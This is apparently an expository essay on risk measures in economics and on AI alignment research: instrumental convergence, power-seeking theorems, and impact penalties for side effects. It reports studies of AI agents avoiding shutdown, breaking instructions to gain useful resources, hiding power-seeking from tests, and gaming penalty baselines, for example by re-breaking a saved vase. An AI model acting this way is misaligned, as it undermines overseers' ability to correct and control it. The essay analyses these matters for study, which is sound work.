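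In most pairs of gambles, neither dominates the other. Gamble C, for example, is an even chance of winning $60 or losing $20, so both its prize and its loss are smaller than A's. People who all want more money can reasonably disagree about whether to take A or C. Dominance also cannot settle whether to accept A or refuse it, since A might leave a person better or worse off than refusing.

If we also assume that people dislike uncertainty about money, we can rank more pairs. Replacing A's $120 prize with an even chance of $100 or $140 keeps the average the same but adds uncertainty, so anyone who dislikes uncertainty prefers the original. This is an example of second-order stochastic dominance. The two assumptions together also imply that people prefer C to A. Taking C instead of A leaves a person $80 better off after a loss and only $60 worse off after a win, and for someone who dislikes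 uncertainty, a dollar matters more after a loss. But the assumptions don't determine whether a person should accept A or refuse it, because its average gain of $10 is enough for some people who dislike uncertainty and too little for others.

Some common measures of risk give every gamble a number but fail to respect dominance, meaning that they don't always rate a gamble as less risky when its outcomes improve. The standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, stays the same if we add $1,000 to every outcome. Banks often use value at risk, which at a 95 per cent confidence level is the largest loss left after ignoring the worst outcomes, up to a combined probability of 5 per cent. Aumann and Serrano (2007), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, describe a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 94 per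 cent chance of winning $100,000. Its value at risk is $1, and would still be $1 if the million-dollar loss were only $1.

### The Aumann-Serrano index

Aumann and Serrano wanted an index of riskiness that gives every gamble a number and agrees with dominance wherever dominance applies. Their main axiom connects riskiness with people's aversion to risk. Suppose Ann is more risk-averse than Bob, in the strong sense that Bob would accept, at any level of wealth, every gamble that Ann accepts at some level of wealth. If Ann accepts a gamble, Bob should accept any gamble that the index rates as less risky. The other axiom is that doubling the stakes doubles the riskiness.

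They prove that these axioms determine the index completely except for its unit. The riskiness of a gamble g is the positive number R that solves

E[exp(−g/R)] = 1,

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. For gamble A, the equation is ½exp(−120/R) + ½exp(100/R) = 1. The solution is R ≈ 602, since the two exponentials are then about 0.819 and 1.181, which average 1.

The $602 measures how much tolerance for risk a person needs to accept A. Economists use the utility function −exp(−w/T) to represent people whose answer to a gamble never depends on how rich they are. Here w is the person's wealth, and T is a sum of money that is larger for people who mind risk less. Someone with a T of $602 is indifferent to A, someone with a T of $700 accepts it, and someone with a T of $500 refuses it.

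Real people usually take more risks when they are richer. The index is an approximate guide for a person whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Aumann and Serrano show that she accepts a gamble if even its worst outcome would leave her with more than R, and refuses it if even its best outcome would leave her with less. She therefore accepts A if she has more than about $702 and refuses it if she has less than about $482.

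The index covers only gambles that might lose money but gain on average, which excludes most casino games. Schnytzer and Westreich's *A General Index of Inherent Risk* extends it to gambles that lose on average and applies the extended version to roulette and horse betting.

### The Foster-Hart measure

Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, also propose a measure that depends only on the gamble. Theirs is the level of wealth below which it becomes risky to accept it. It is the number R that solves

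E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

For gamble A, this means (1 + 120/R) × (1 − 100/R) = 1. Multiplying out gives 20/R = 12,000/R², so R is 600.

To see what the $600 means, suppose a woman has $200 and accepts A. She ends up with $320 or $100, which multiplies her wealth by 1.6 or 0.5. If she keeps accepting such gambles, with stakes in proportion to her wealth, one win and one loss together multiply it by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Wins and losses are about equally common in the long run, so she is almost certain to lose nearly everything, even though each gamble is favourable on average. If she starts with $1,200, a win multiplies her wealth by 1.1 and a loss by about 0.917. The product is slightly more than 1, so her wealth tends to grow. At $600, the factors are 1.2 and 5/6, and their product is exactly 1.

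Foster and Hart (2013) later describe this critical wealth as separating bad investments, such as those that lead to bankruptcy, from good ones, such as those that lead to growing wealth. *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* reports that the equation has no solution for many common gambles with a continuous range of outcomes. It extends the measure so that the riskiness of many of these gambles equals their largest possible loss.

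The two measures are nearly equal for gamble A, but they can differ greatly for other gambles. Suppose gamble D has a 99 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $650. Solving both equations gives the following figures.

| | Aumann-Serrano | Foster-Hart |
|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of +$120 or −$100 | $602 | $600 |
| D: 99% chance of +$100, 1% chance of −$650 | $171 | Just over $650 |

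A is much riskier than D by the Aumann-Serrano index, because D's large loss is so unlikely, but D is riskier by the Foster-Hart measure. D's Foster-Hart riskiness has to exceed $650 however unlikely the loss is, because a person with exactly $650 who loses has nothing left to recover with.

The Foster-Hart measure and the Aumann-Serrano index both depend only on a gamble's prizes and probabilities, so no further fact about the gambles can show which ranking is correct. The Foster-Hart measure suits someone who wants above all to avoid ruin over a lifetime of gambles, while the Aumann-Serrano index suits someone who wants to know how much risk tolerance a single gamble requires. People have to decide which of these they care about before they can use either number.

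### How objective are these measures?

Aumann and Serrano say that riskiness is objective, because it is the same for everyone, while desirability is subjective. They compare riskiness to temperature. Two people can disagree about whether a room is too cold while agreeing that it is 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

The comparison is right in one respect, since everyone who solves the equation for gamble A will get 602. But Aumann and Serrano get their equation by assuming that people want more money and dislike risk. They describe riskiness as what risk-averse people dislike about a gamble, so the number can be a poor guide for people with other attitudes.

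Aumann and Serrano's index can mislead even people who dislike risk. In one of their examples, one gamble is an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3, with a riskiness of 7.7. Another has a 1 in 8 chance of winning $15 and a 7 in 8 chance of losing $1, with a riskiness of 9.2. Both gain $1 on average, but an extremely cautious person prefers the second, despite its higher riskiness, because the most they can lose is $1 rather than $3. Aumann and Serrano accept this and say that no single number captures everything that matters about a gamble.

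A tenant who has $580 and will be evicted tomorrow unless she pays $700 has a better reason to ignore the numbers. By the Foster-Hart measure, she is too poor to accept gamble A. But if she refuses it, she will certainly lose her home, and if she accepts, she has an even chance of keeping it. If keeping her home is worth 1 to her and losing it is worth 0, accepting raises her expected utility from 0 to 0.5, so the gamble is an opportunity given what she wants.

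Someone also has to translate events into gains and losses before either measure can be applied. A frost has no riskiness of its own, because the formulas apply to sums of money and the frost is worth different sums to different people. The trader's contract has a 0.7 chance of losing 20 and a 0.3 chance of gaining 120, so its Aumann-Serrano riskiness is about 65.

For the grower, the answer depends on the baseline. Without heaters, he earns 100 in a mild winter and 20 in a frosty one. If the baseline is zero, he never loses anything, and Aumann and Serrano assign zero riskiness to gambles without losses. If the baseline is what he earns in a mild winter, he has a 0.3 chance of losing 80 and no chance of gaining, and they assign infinite riskiness to gambles that do not gain on average. When a person can refuse a gamble, the natural baseline is what she would have if she refused it. The grower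 has no such baseline because he cannot refuse the winter.

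## Are some events good or bad for almost every goal?

Nearly everybody wants more money, so we can assume this when we measure risk. Other judgements of good and bad may work the same way. If an event would set back nearly every goal an agent might have, we can call it bad for the agent without knowing which goal the agent has.

The AI researcher Alex Turner imagines Pebblehoarders, robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all the pebbles on their planet turned into obsidian, which they regard as worthless, it would be a disaster for them, but a human would have no reason to mind unless she cared about the robots. If torturers took over a distant planet, humans would be horrified and Pebblehoarders would not. Turner says such events have value impact, because they matter only to agents with certain values. A meteor striking the Earth has objective impact. Humans and Pebblehoarders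 living there would all have reason to fear it, since even a Pebblehoarder must survive to collect pebbles.

"Objective" here means that agents with very different goals would agree, even if the event doesn't matter everywhere. A Pebblehoarder at home on its own planet, for example, can ignore the meteor. Many events have both value impact and objective impact. A promotion has value impact for someone who likes the new job, and objective impact because the extra pay is useful for many purposes.

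Turner's concept of impact is close to what we have called goal-relative value. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner describes impact as something that only agents experience, when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. When a passenger gives an address to a taxi driver who does not mind where he goes, the driver learns something that changes what he does next. But the address has no impact on him in Turner's sense, because he can still get what he wants just as well.

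### Useful for almost anything

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates the usefulness of survival by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

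Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what is useful to have with a claim about what agents will pursue. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

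These are good objections to the prediction that an advanced AI system will try to seize power, which is what Bostrom's readers mostly worry about. They are weaker objections to the claim that some events are good for almost any goal. If a stranger gave Gallow a billion dollars, the gift would be an opportunity even though the money was not worth pursuing.

It is also unclear what it means to help a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. One candidate is that an event promotes a goal by making its achievement more probable, as in Finlay's theory of "good", but this also requires a baseline probability for comparison.

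### The junction

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of part of the thesis. It represents an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another, possibly with some randomness. A goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

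Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to end state A, where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction, from which it can move to end state B, C or D and stay there. The agent is patient, so the reward of its final state matters far more than any rewards it collects on the way.

We do not know the agent's goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, for example by picking each at random between 0 and 1. The chance of a tie is zero, and each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go to A if A is best and to the junction otherwise, so the junction is the right choice for three quarters of goals.

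This result depends on the agent being able to choose where to go from the junction. If a die roll sent it to B, C or D, it would have to compare A with their average. With rewards picked evenly between 0 and 1, that average is as likely to be below A as above it, so the junction would be best for only half of goals.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average value an agent could attain from a state:

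POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward of the present state, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from now on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. E is the average over the distribution of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

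At A, the agent gets A's reward forever, so its power is the average of one number picked between 0 and 1, which is 1/2. At the junction, it can take the best of three such numbers, which averages 3/4. The calculation resembles Kreps's value of a menu, except that it averages over the goals an agent might have instead of the dishes a diner might feel like. Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for the value of reachable outcomes, but it needs a distribution of goals to supply those values.

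### Why most goals favour the junction

The theorem does not rely on any particular distribution. If a goal makes A the best state, swapping the rewards of A and B produces a goal that makes the junction the right choice. Different goals remain different after the swap, so the goals that favour A cannot outnumber those that favour the junction.

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among rearranged goals. Suppose a goal assigns rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 to A, B, C and D. There are 24 ways to distribute these rewards among the four states. A gets the 10 in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18, so the junction wins by 18 votes to 6. In the theorem, an action is best for "most" goals if it never loses such a vote, whichever goal we start from.

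The swap works because the environment is symmetrical. If we relabel A as B, the agent can do everything from the junction that it could have done at A, so the junction's options contain a copy of A's. The theorem for patient agents also requires that the end states being compared do not overlap with the remaining ones. Irregular chance events can easily break the symmetry, and Turner and colleagues leave environments that are only nearly symmetrical to later work.

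Shutdown is their main application. A permanently switched-off machine stays in one state, while a running machine can usually reach many. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's screens have nothing to do with the usual score, but for most of them a patient player should still avoid the ghost.

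An action that gives an agent more power is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leaves three end states within reach and another leaves only two of them. With rewards picked between 0 and 1, the position after the first move has a power of 3/4 and the position after the second has a power of 2/3. But the more powerful position is the right choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

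### No neutral way to draw a goal

Suppose the agent's designers want it to end up in A, and their training adds 0.5 to A's reward. The rewards of B, C and D still lie between 0 and 1, but A's now lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Half the time A's reward is above 1, which makes A certain to be best. When A's reward is some number a below 1, the chance that it beats all three others is a³. Adding up these cases gives 1/2 + (1 − 0.5⁴)/4, or about 0.73, so A is now best for about 73 per cent of goals and the junction for about 27 per cent. Measured power changes too, because A's average reward is now 1 while the junction's is still 3/4.

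This does not contradict the theorem, because the count also includes the distributions that give the extra 0.5 to B, C or D, and those three outnumber the one that gives it to A. But the designers did not choose among the four at random. Thorstad makes this objection using the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he values these outcomes at 1 and −100, swapping the numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one. The number of rearrangements that favour an action is little evidence of what an agent will do unless the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements.

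Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but it is a claim about how well training works, and a theorem about rearranged goals cannot prove it.

Even someone who knows nothing about the training has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If we replace A with ten end states that differ only in how the agent counts sheep, and draw all thirteen rewards independently, one of the sheep-counting states is best for 10/13 of goals, or about 77 per cent. The argument that machines would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most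 of them would enter Dreamland.

The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all ten ways of counting sheep about equally. Thorstad sympathises but points out that this reply gives up the method of counting states. Somebody has to decide which differences matter before drawing the rewards, just as somebody had to decide whether teaching at two neighbouring schools was one option or two.

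A less serious problem is that some agents might consider every outcome equally good, and so lose nothing when the meteor hits. Turner replies that such agents are contrived and would not do much anyway. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives them a probability of zero, reasoning that a system that values everything equally has in effect no goals. This is reasonable, but it does not exclude agents that have goals and want A. Those agents may be rare in a mathematical space of goals but common in practice, because a manufacturer that wants customers to be able to switch its machines off has a reason to build such agents.

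### Is survival good for most goals?

Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, might have any desires at all, and asks what she would do if her desires were picked at random. Under Gallow's assumptions, no possible world is more likely than any other to satisfy her, and how much she likes some worlds is no evidence of how much she likes the rest. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one preserves her life and the other ends it.

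The answer was different in the four-state example because the agent had another choice to make at the junction. Gallow agrees that Sia is somewhat biased towards acts that give her more choices later, but denies that this is the same as a bias towards survival, resources or power.

Gallow also finds that an agent with three or more acts available is biased towards those that leave less to chance, at least if her desires for different worlds follow the same bell curve. An act whose outcome is certain will sometimes lead to what she most wants, whereas a gamble offers only a chance of it and so is less often her best choice. In one example, she chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias may even make her less likely to choose to survive, because the future may be harder to predict with a powerful new agent in it.

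A natural objection is that desires are not independent in this way. A person who enjoys a world with a million paperclips will probably enjoy one with a million and one. In a discussion of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks critics which distribution over desires they would use instead. Anyone who says that Sia's desires will "likely" favour power needs one, he argues. The question is fair, and every answer I know of already assumes something about what she wants.

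Tarsney defends part of the thesis for every distribution over goals that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of goals in advance, and almost never produces an agent that values everything equally. He compares two positions by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers everything the other does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

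According to Tarsney, survival usually fits this description because a dead agent cannot act, while a living agent can act or do nothing, whichever serves its goals. If doing nothing while alive counts as the same outcome as being dead, survival adds options without removing any. Gallow disagrees with Tarsney and counts them as different outcomes, because an agent might care about the difference. Some people do, such as a patient who has refused resuscitation and would not accept lying still in a hospital bed as a substitute for dying.

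Tarsney admits that in real choices, one option seldom makes possible everything the others do. A fellowship abroad and a job at home each make possible some things that the other rules out. He proves that no measure of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options, so we often cannot predict what an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. The claim that agents tend to pursue power is more useful when one option is near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything gives up very little by choosing it.

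### Goals that are too small

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that power and resources are useful only to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from them. An agent's goals may also consist in following rules, and those rules might forbid gaining power even when it would be useful. Gallow's example of a small goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. An agent with this goal has no reason to acquire a fleet of lorries or improve its own mind first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

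The four-state example shows how patience matters. Suppose the junction has a reward of its own, also picked between 0 and 1, which the agent collects for one step as it passes through. An agent with discount factor γ should choose the junction if

(1 − γ) × (junction's reward) + γ × (best of B, C and D)

is greater than A's reward. Since A's reward is picked evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average of the expression, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. For an agent that cares only about the next step, γ is 0 and the junction is best for half of goals. At γ = 0.5 it is best for 62.5 per cent, and only as γ approaches 1 does the figure reach 75.

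Ngo thinks an AI system trained on small tasks might still develop larger goals. Humans evolved in small groups, but some now try to influence the whole world or the distant future. Developers also have a commercial reason to want systems with larger goals, because work such as running a company requires plans that last for years.

### Do trained systems behave this way?

The theorem applies to optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible, and trained systems rarely have those. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore extend the argument to retargetable decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their settings. In 2023, however, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the theorem. Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant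 to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Turner objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Rewards shape a system's behaviour, but the resulting system need not be trying to get rewards.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten language models as agents working in a computer terminal. The tasks were realistic and had low stakes, so that the models would be less likely to notice the test or play a role. In each task, an agent could break an instruction to do something useful for certain goals. The researchers varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the instruction was and whether there was an honest way to finish the task. Programs then checked what the agent had done.

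Over 1,680 trials, most of the models broke instructions in this way rarely but systematically. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three of the tasks for 84.9 per cent. If the behaviour came only from having goals, we would expect it to be spread more evenly, so the models' training and the details of the tasks probably matter a lot. But the experiment does not test the theorem directly. To do that, researchers would have to keep the environment the same, give a system many different goals and count how many led it to keep its options open.

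Other studies look at what models write. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved during training. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent goals, with 0.5 as the threshold. Because the ratings depend on the judge, the study also measures how often two judge models agree.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adds a short instruction to each prompt. One version encourages the model to keep control of the resources it needs, and another forbids deception and resistance to shutdown. The difference between the rates of convergent answers under the two instructions measures how easily users can steer the model. A large difference would be evidence that the model follows instructions, but it would not show what the model does without them.

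*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites research in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the theorem, but it may also be because the games rewarded players for gaining power. The paper also warns that punishing a system whenever someone sees it seeking power could teach it to seek power discreetly, which would make reassuring test results harder to trust.

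### Agreement among goals

Even if the junction were best for 99 per cent of goals instead of 75, an agent that wanted A would still be making a mistake by going there. A stranger who didn't know the agent's goal could use the percentage to guess what would be good for it, but the percentage would no longer matter once the stranger learned that the agent wanted A.

Agents can also want the same useful thing and disagree about an event. The grower and the trader both want money, but only one of them welcomes the frost. Instrumental convergence often makes conflict more likely, because it gives agents with unrelated goals a reason to want the same land, money or computers. The meteor is different because it kills nearly everyone who might have gained from it.

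Such an event comes as close as anything to being bad regardless of goals, but it is bad because it stops particular agents from getting what they want. Anyone who agrees with Moore that losing a beautiful planet where nobody had ever lived would also be bad needs a different argument, because there is nobody there whose goals the loss could frustrate.

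## Can a machine pick out bad outcomes without being told what people value?

A machine that works for people has to avoid outcomes those people would regret, and its designers cannot list all of them in advance. If they reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, for example, the reward does not cover the vase in its path. They would not need a list if the machine could work out for itself which effects are bad.

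### The cancer cure

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine can't pick out bad outcomes from knowledge of physical facts alone. *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system that has to cure cancer without causing any important side effects. If the cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, it probably doesn't matter much. If it raises her serotonin by 5 per cent and noticeably changes her mood, most people would say it matters a great deal. The two changes are the same size, but people care about their moods and not about their hormone levels as such.

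"Important side effect" is therefore a value-laden category, meaning one that nobody can apply reliably without knowing what people value. "Poison" is another, because two people can agree about everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison.

Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they use "common sense" for two different abilities. A system can learn what a substance does to the body by studying biology, just as a chess program can learn when not to fight for the centre. But however well the system predicts a poison's effects, it has no reason to withhold the poison unless it also prefers that people not suffer them.

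A perfect model of the world would include some information about the boundary between important and unimportant effects, because the world includes people. It would predict that the patient will complain about her mood and not about her thyroid. But according to the Arbital entry, the boundary is so irregular that describing it in terms of hormones and cells might take a very long message, and a system that predicts well would not automatically identify it as the boundary its designers meant. A system could also predict the patient's complaint and give it no weight.

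### Penalising every large effect

Arbital suggests that "any effect" may be easier to specify than "bad effect", because a broad category can be simpler than a narrow one inside it. For example, one sentence can describe a library of every possible book, but describing a library that contains only one book takes as many words as the book. The designers could therefore tell the system to cure the cancer while changing as little else as possible, and to check any remaining changes with them. The system would then report both the thyroid hormone and the serotonin, which would waste some of the designers' time but alert them to the change that matters.

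Turner gives another reason for this approach in *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts. A safeguard is supposed to work when the main plan fails. If the main plan is to teach a machine human values, a safeguard that relies on the machine having learned them will fail at the same time.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, for example, so the reward for the omelette has to be able to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty depends on a baseline situation and on a measure of how far the actual situation differs from it.

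Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

N is the number of possible states, and R(x, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from situation x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. If the agent could have reached 100 states and its last action put 40 of them out of reach, the penalty is 0.4.

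Relative reachability was tested in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can never restore the exact starting position. A cruder penalty that measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline (here, the starting position) therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and agents trained with it took the short route. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer one, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

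### Compared with what?

Choosing a baseline turned out to be difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tried an obvious candidate, the world as it was when the agent started, in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. Agents penalized using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

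The designers could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent lets him eat. But this baseline fails in another gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Many of the agents saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An AI system that had cured a patient's cancer would likewise have a reason to make sure she still died.

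A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an example in which we want the agent to undo what it did. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. This baseline penalizes the robot for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty.

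The robot should close the door again because it opened the door only to get to the shops. The other agent should not undo its rescue of the vase, because keeping the vase intact was the point of its task. To tell the two cases apart, the designers have to know what the task is for. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem is unsolved.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. If a system driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the system's behavior is compared with that crash, it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

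### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. Turner and colleagues call this attainable utility preservation. In a later version, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

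R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the reward for the task and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most value the agent can expect to attain on auxiliary goal i if it starts with action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the most it can expect if it starts by doing nothing. The designers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot gets a reward of 5 for delivering a part by the short route, where it knocks over a tin of paint, and 4 for the long route, where it doesn't. It also has three auxiliary goals, whose attainable values are 10, 8 and 6 if it does nothing. After the short route, these values would be 4, 8 and 3, an average change of 3. After the long route, they would be 10, 7 and 6, an average change of one third. The following table shows the robot's total reward.

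| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, paint spilled | 4.7 | 2 | −40 |
| Long route | 3.97 | 3.67 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If λ is 0.1 the robot spills the paint, if it is 1 the robot goes the long way round, and if it is 15 the robot never moves.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes increases in attainable value as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues include increases because an agent that disables its off-switch raises its attainable value for nearly every goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But the formula also penalizes good changes, such as a robot becoming better able to help, so it does not distinguish opportunities from risks.

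Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with a different trap, such as a box beside a corner or a person walking across the agent's path. An agent that could perfectly predict the results of its actions avoided all five traps. An agent using relative reachability, measured against doing nothing from the start, failed the tests with the off-switch and the vase. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the gridworld with the box. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary goals often protects the one the designers forgot to specify.

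### The SafeLife experiments

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a video game with billions of states. It is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. An agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect its points. The researchers counted any disturbance of these patterns as a side effect but did not tell the agent.

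The researchers gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, which nobody had designed with green cells in mind. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They compared this agent with one trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty. Most training runs lasted five million steps, and they averaged results over several sets of eight randomly generated levels.

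| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Points, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These were good results for an agent that had no information about what to avoid. But in two of the tasks, a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects, though agents trained with it earned fewer points. That penalty did badly only when new cells appeared at random, where its agents wandered and usually earned nothing. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary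 goals worked less well than using one, and the researchers could not explain why.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and they remained one after the experiments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which used the same game, still described a measure of side effects that applies in many settings as hard to define. Turner and colleagues themselves warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

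### How values come back in

Turner came to think that researchers, including Turner, were wrong to treat impact as a change in the state of the world. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would be an enormous physical change but would not matter to anyone. Losing your keys can ruin your day, though it changes the world very little. Turner instead describes impact as a change in how well agents can get what they want, which explains both cases.

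This criticism favours attainable utility over reachable states, but it leaves open whose utility to preserve. The formula measures what the robot could attain for its auxiliary goals, whereas the cancer patient cares about what she can attain for hers. If the auxiliary goals are random preferences about blood chemistry, a 5 per cent change in thyroid hormone will on average incur the same penalty as a 5 per cent change in serotonin. The method is better suited to objective impact, such as Turner's meteor, which damages nearly every goal.

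A designer can improve it by choosing the auxiliary goals more carefully. Turner and colleagues suggest training a robot to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, then using these tasks as auxiliary goals when it gets a more ambitious one. The robot would then avoid breaking vases and making messes. This seems sensible, but it works because somebody has chosen goals that people care about. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, and learning the weights from human feedback.

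Somebody also has to decide how finely to describe the world. A robot that walks across a field disturbs the air, and because weather is chaotic, this will eventually change where it rains. If the description includes every raindrop, each step has an enormous effect. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designers then have to choose between a penalty on effects that stops the robot from moving and one too weak to prevent real damage. A coarser description helps only partly, because the robot's steps may still change the weather on a larger scale. People don't usually mind a robot changing the weather slightly, but they would mind a hurricane.

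Even the strength of the penalty depends on values. In the factory example, the robot takes the long route only if λ is above 0.375, and deciding whether to set it that high requires knowing how bad spilled paint is compared with a late delivery. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which represented what the designers wanted. This is a fair way to test whether any strength works, but designers who could write down such a score for a hospital or a factory would not need the penalty.

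Impact measures therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, what people have to specify. Choosing a few settings well may still be much easier than listing every bad outcome.

### What language models learn from people

Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that studies biology and has to be told separately what matters. Language models learn from text in which people complain, warn each other and explain what they regret. A model that predicts this text well must pick up a good deal about what people count as bad, even if nobody has defined "bad" for it.

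A system has to know what people count as bad, apply that knowledge to new cases, and act on it.

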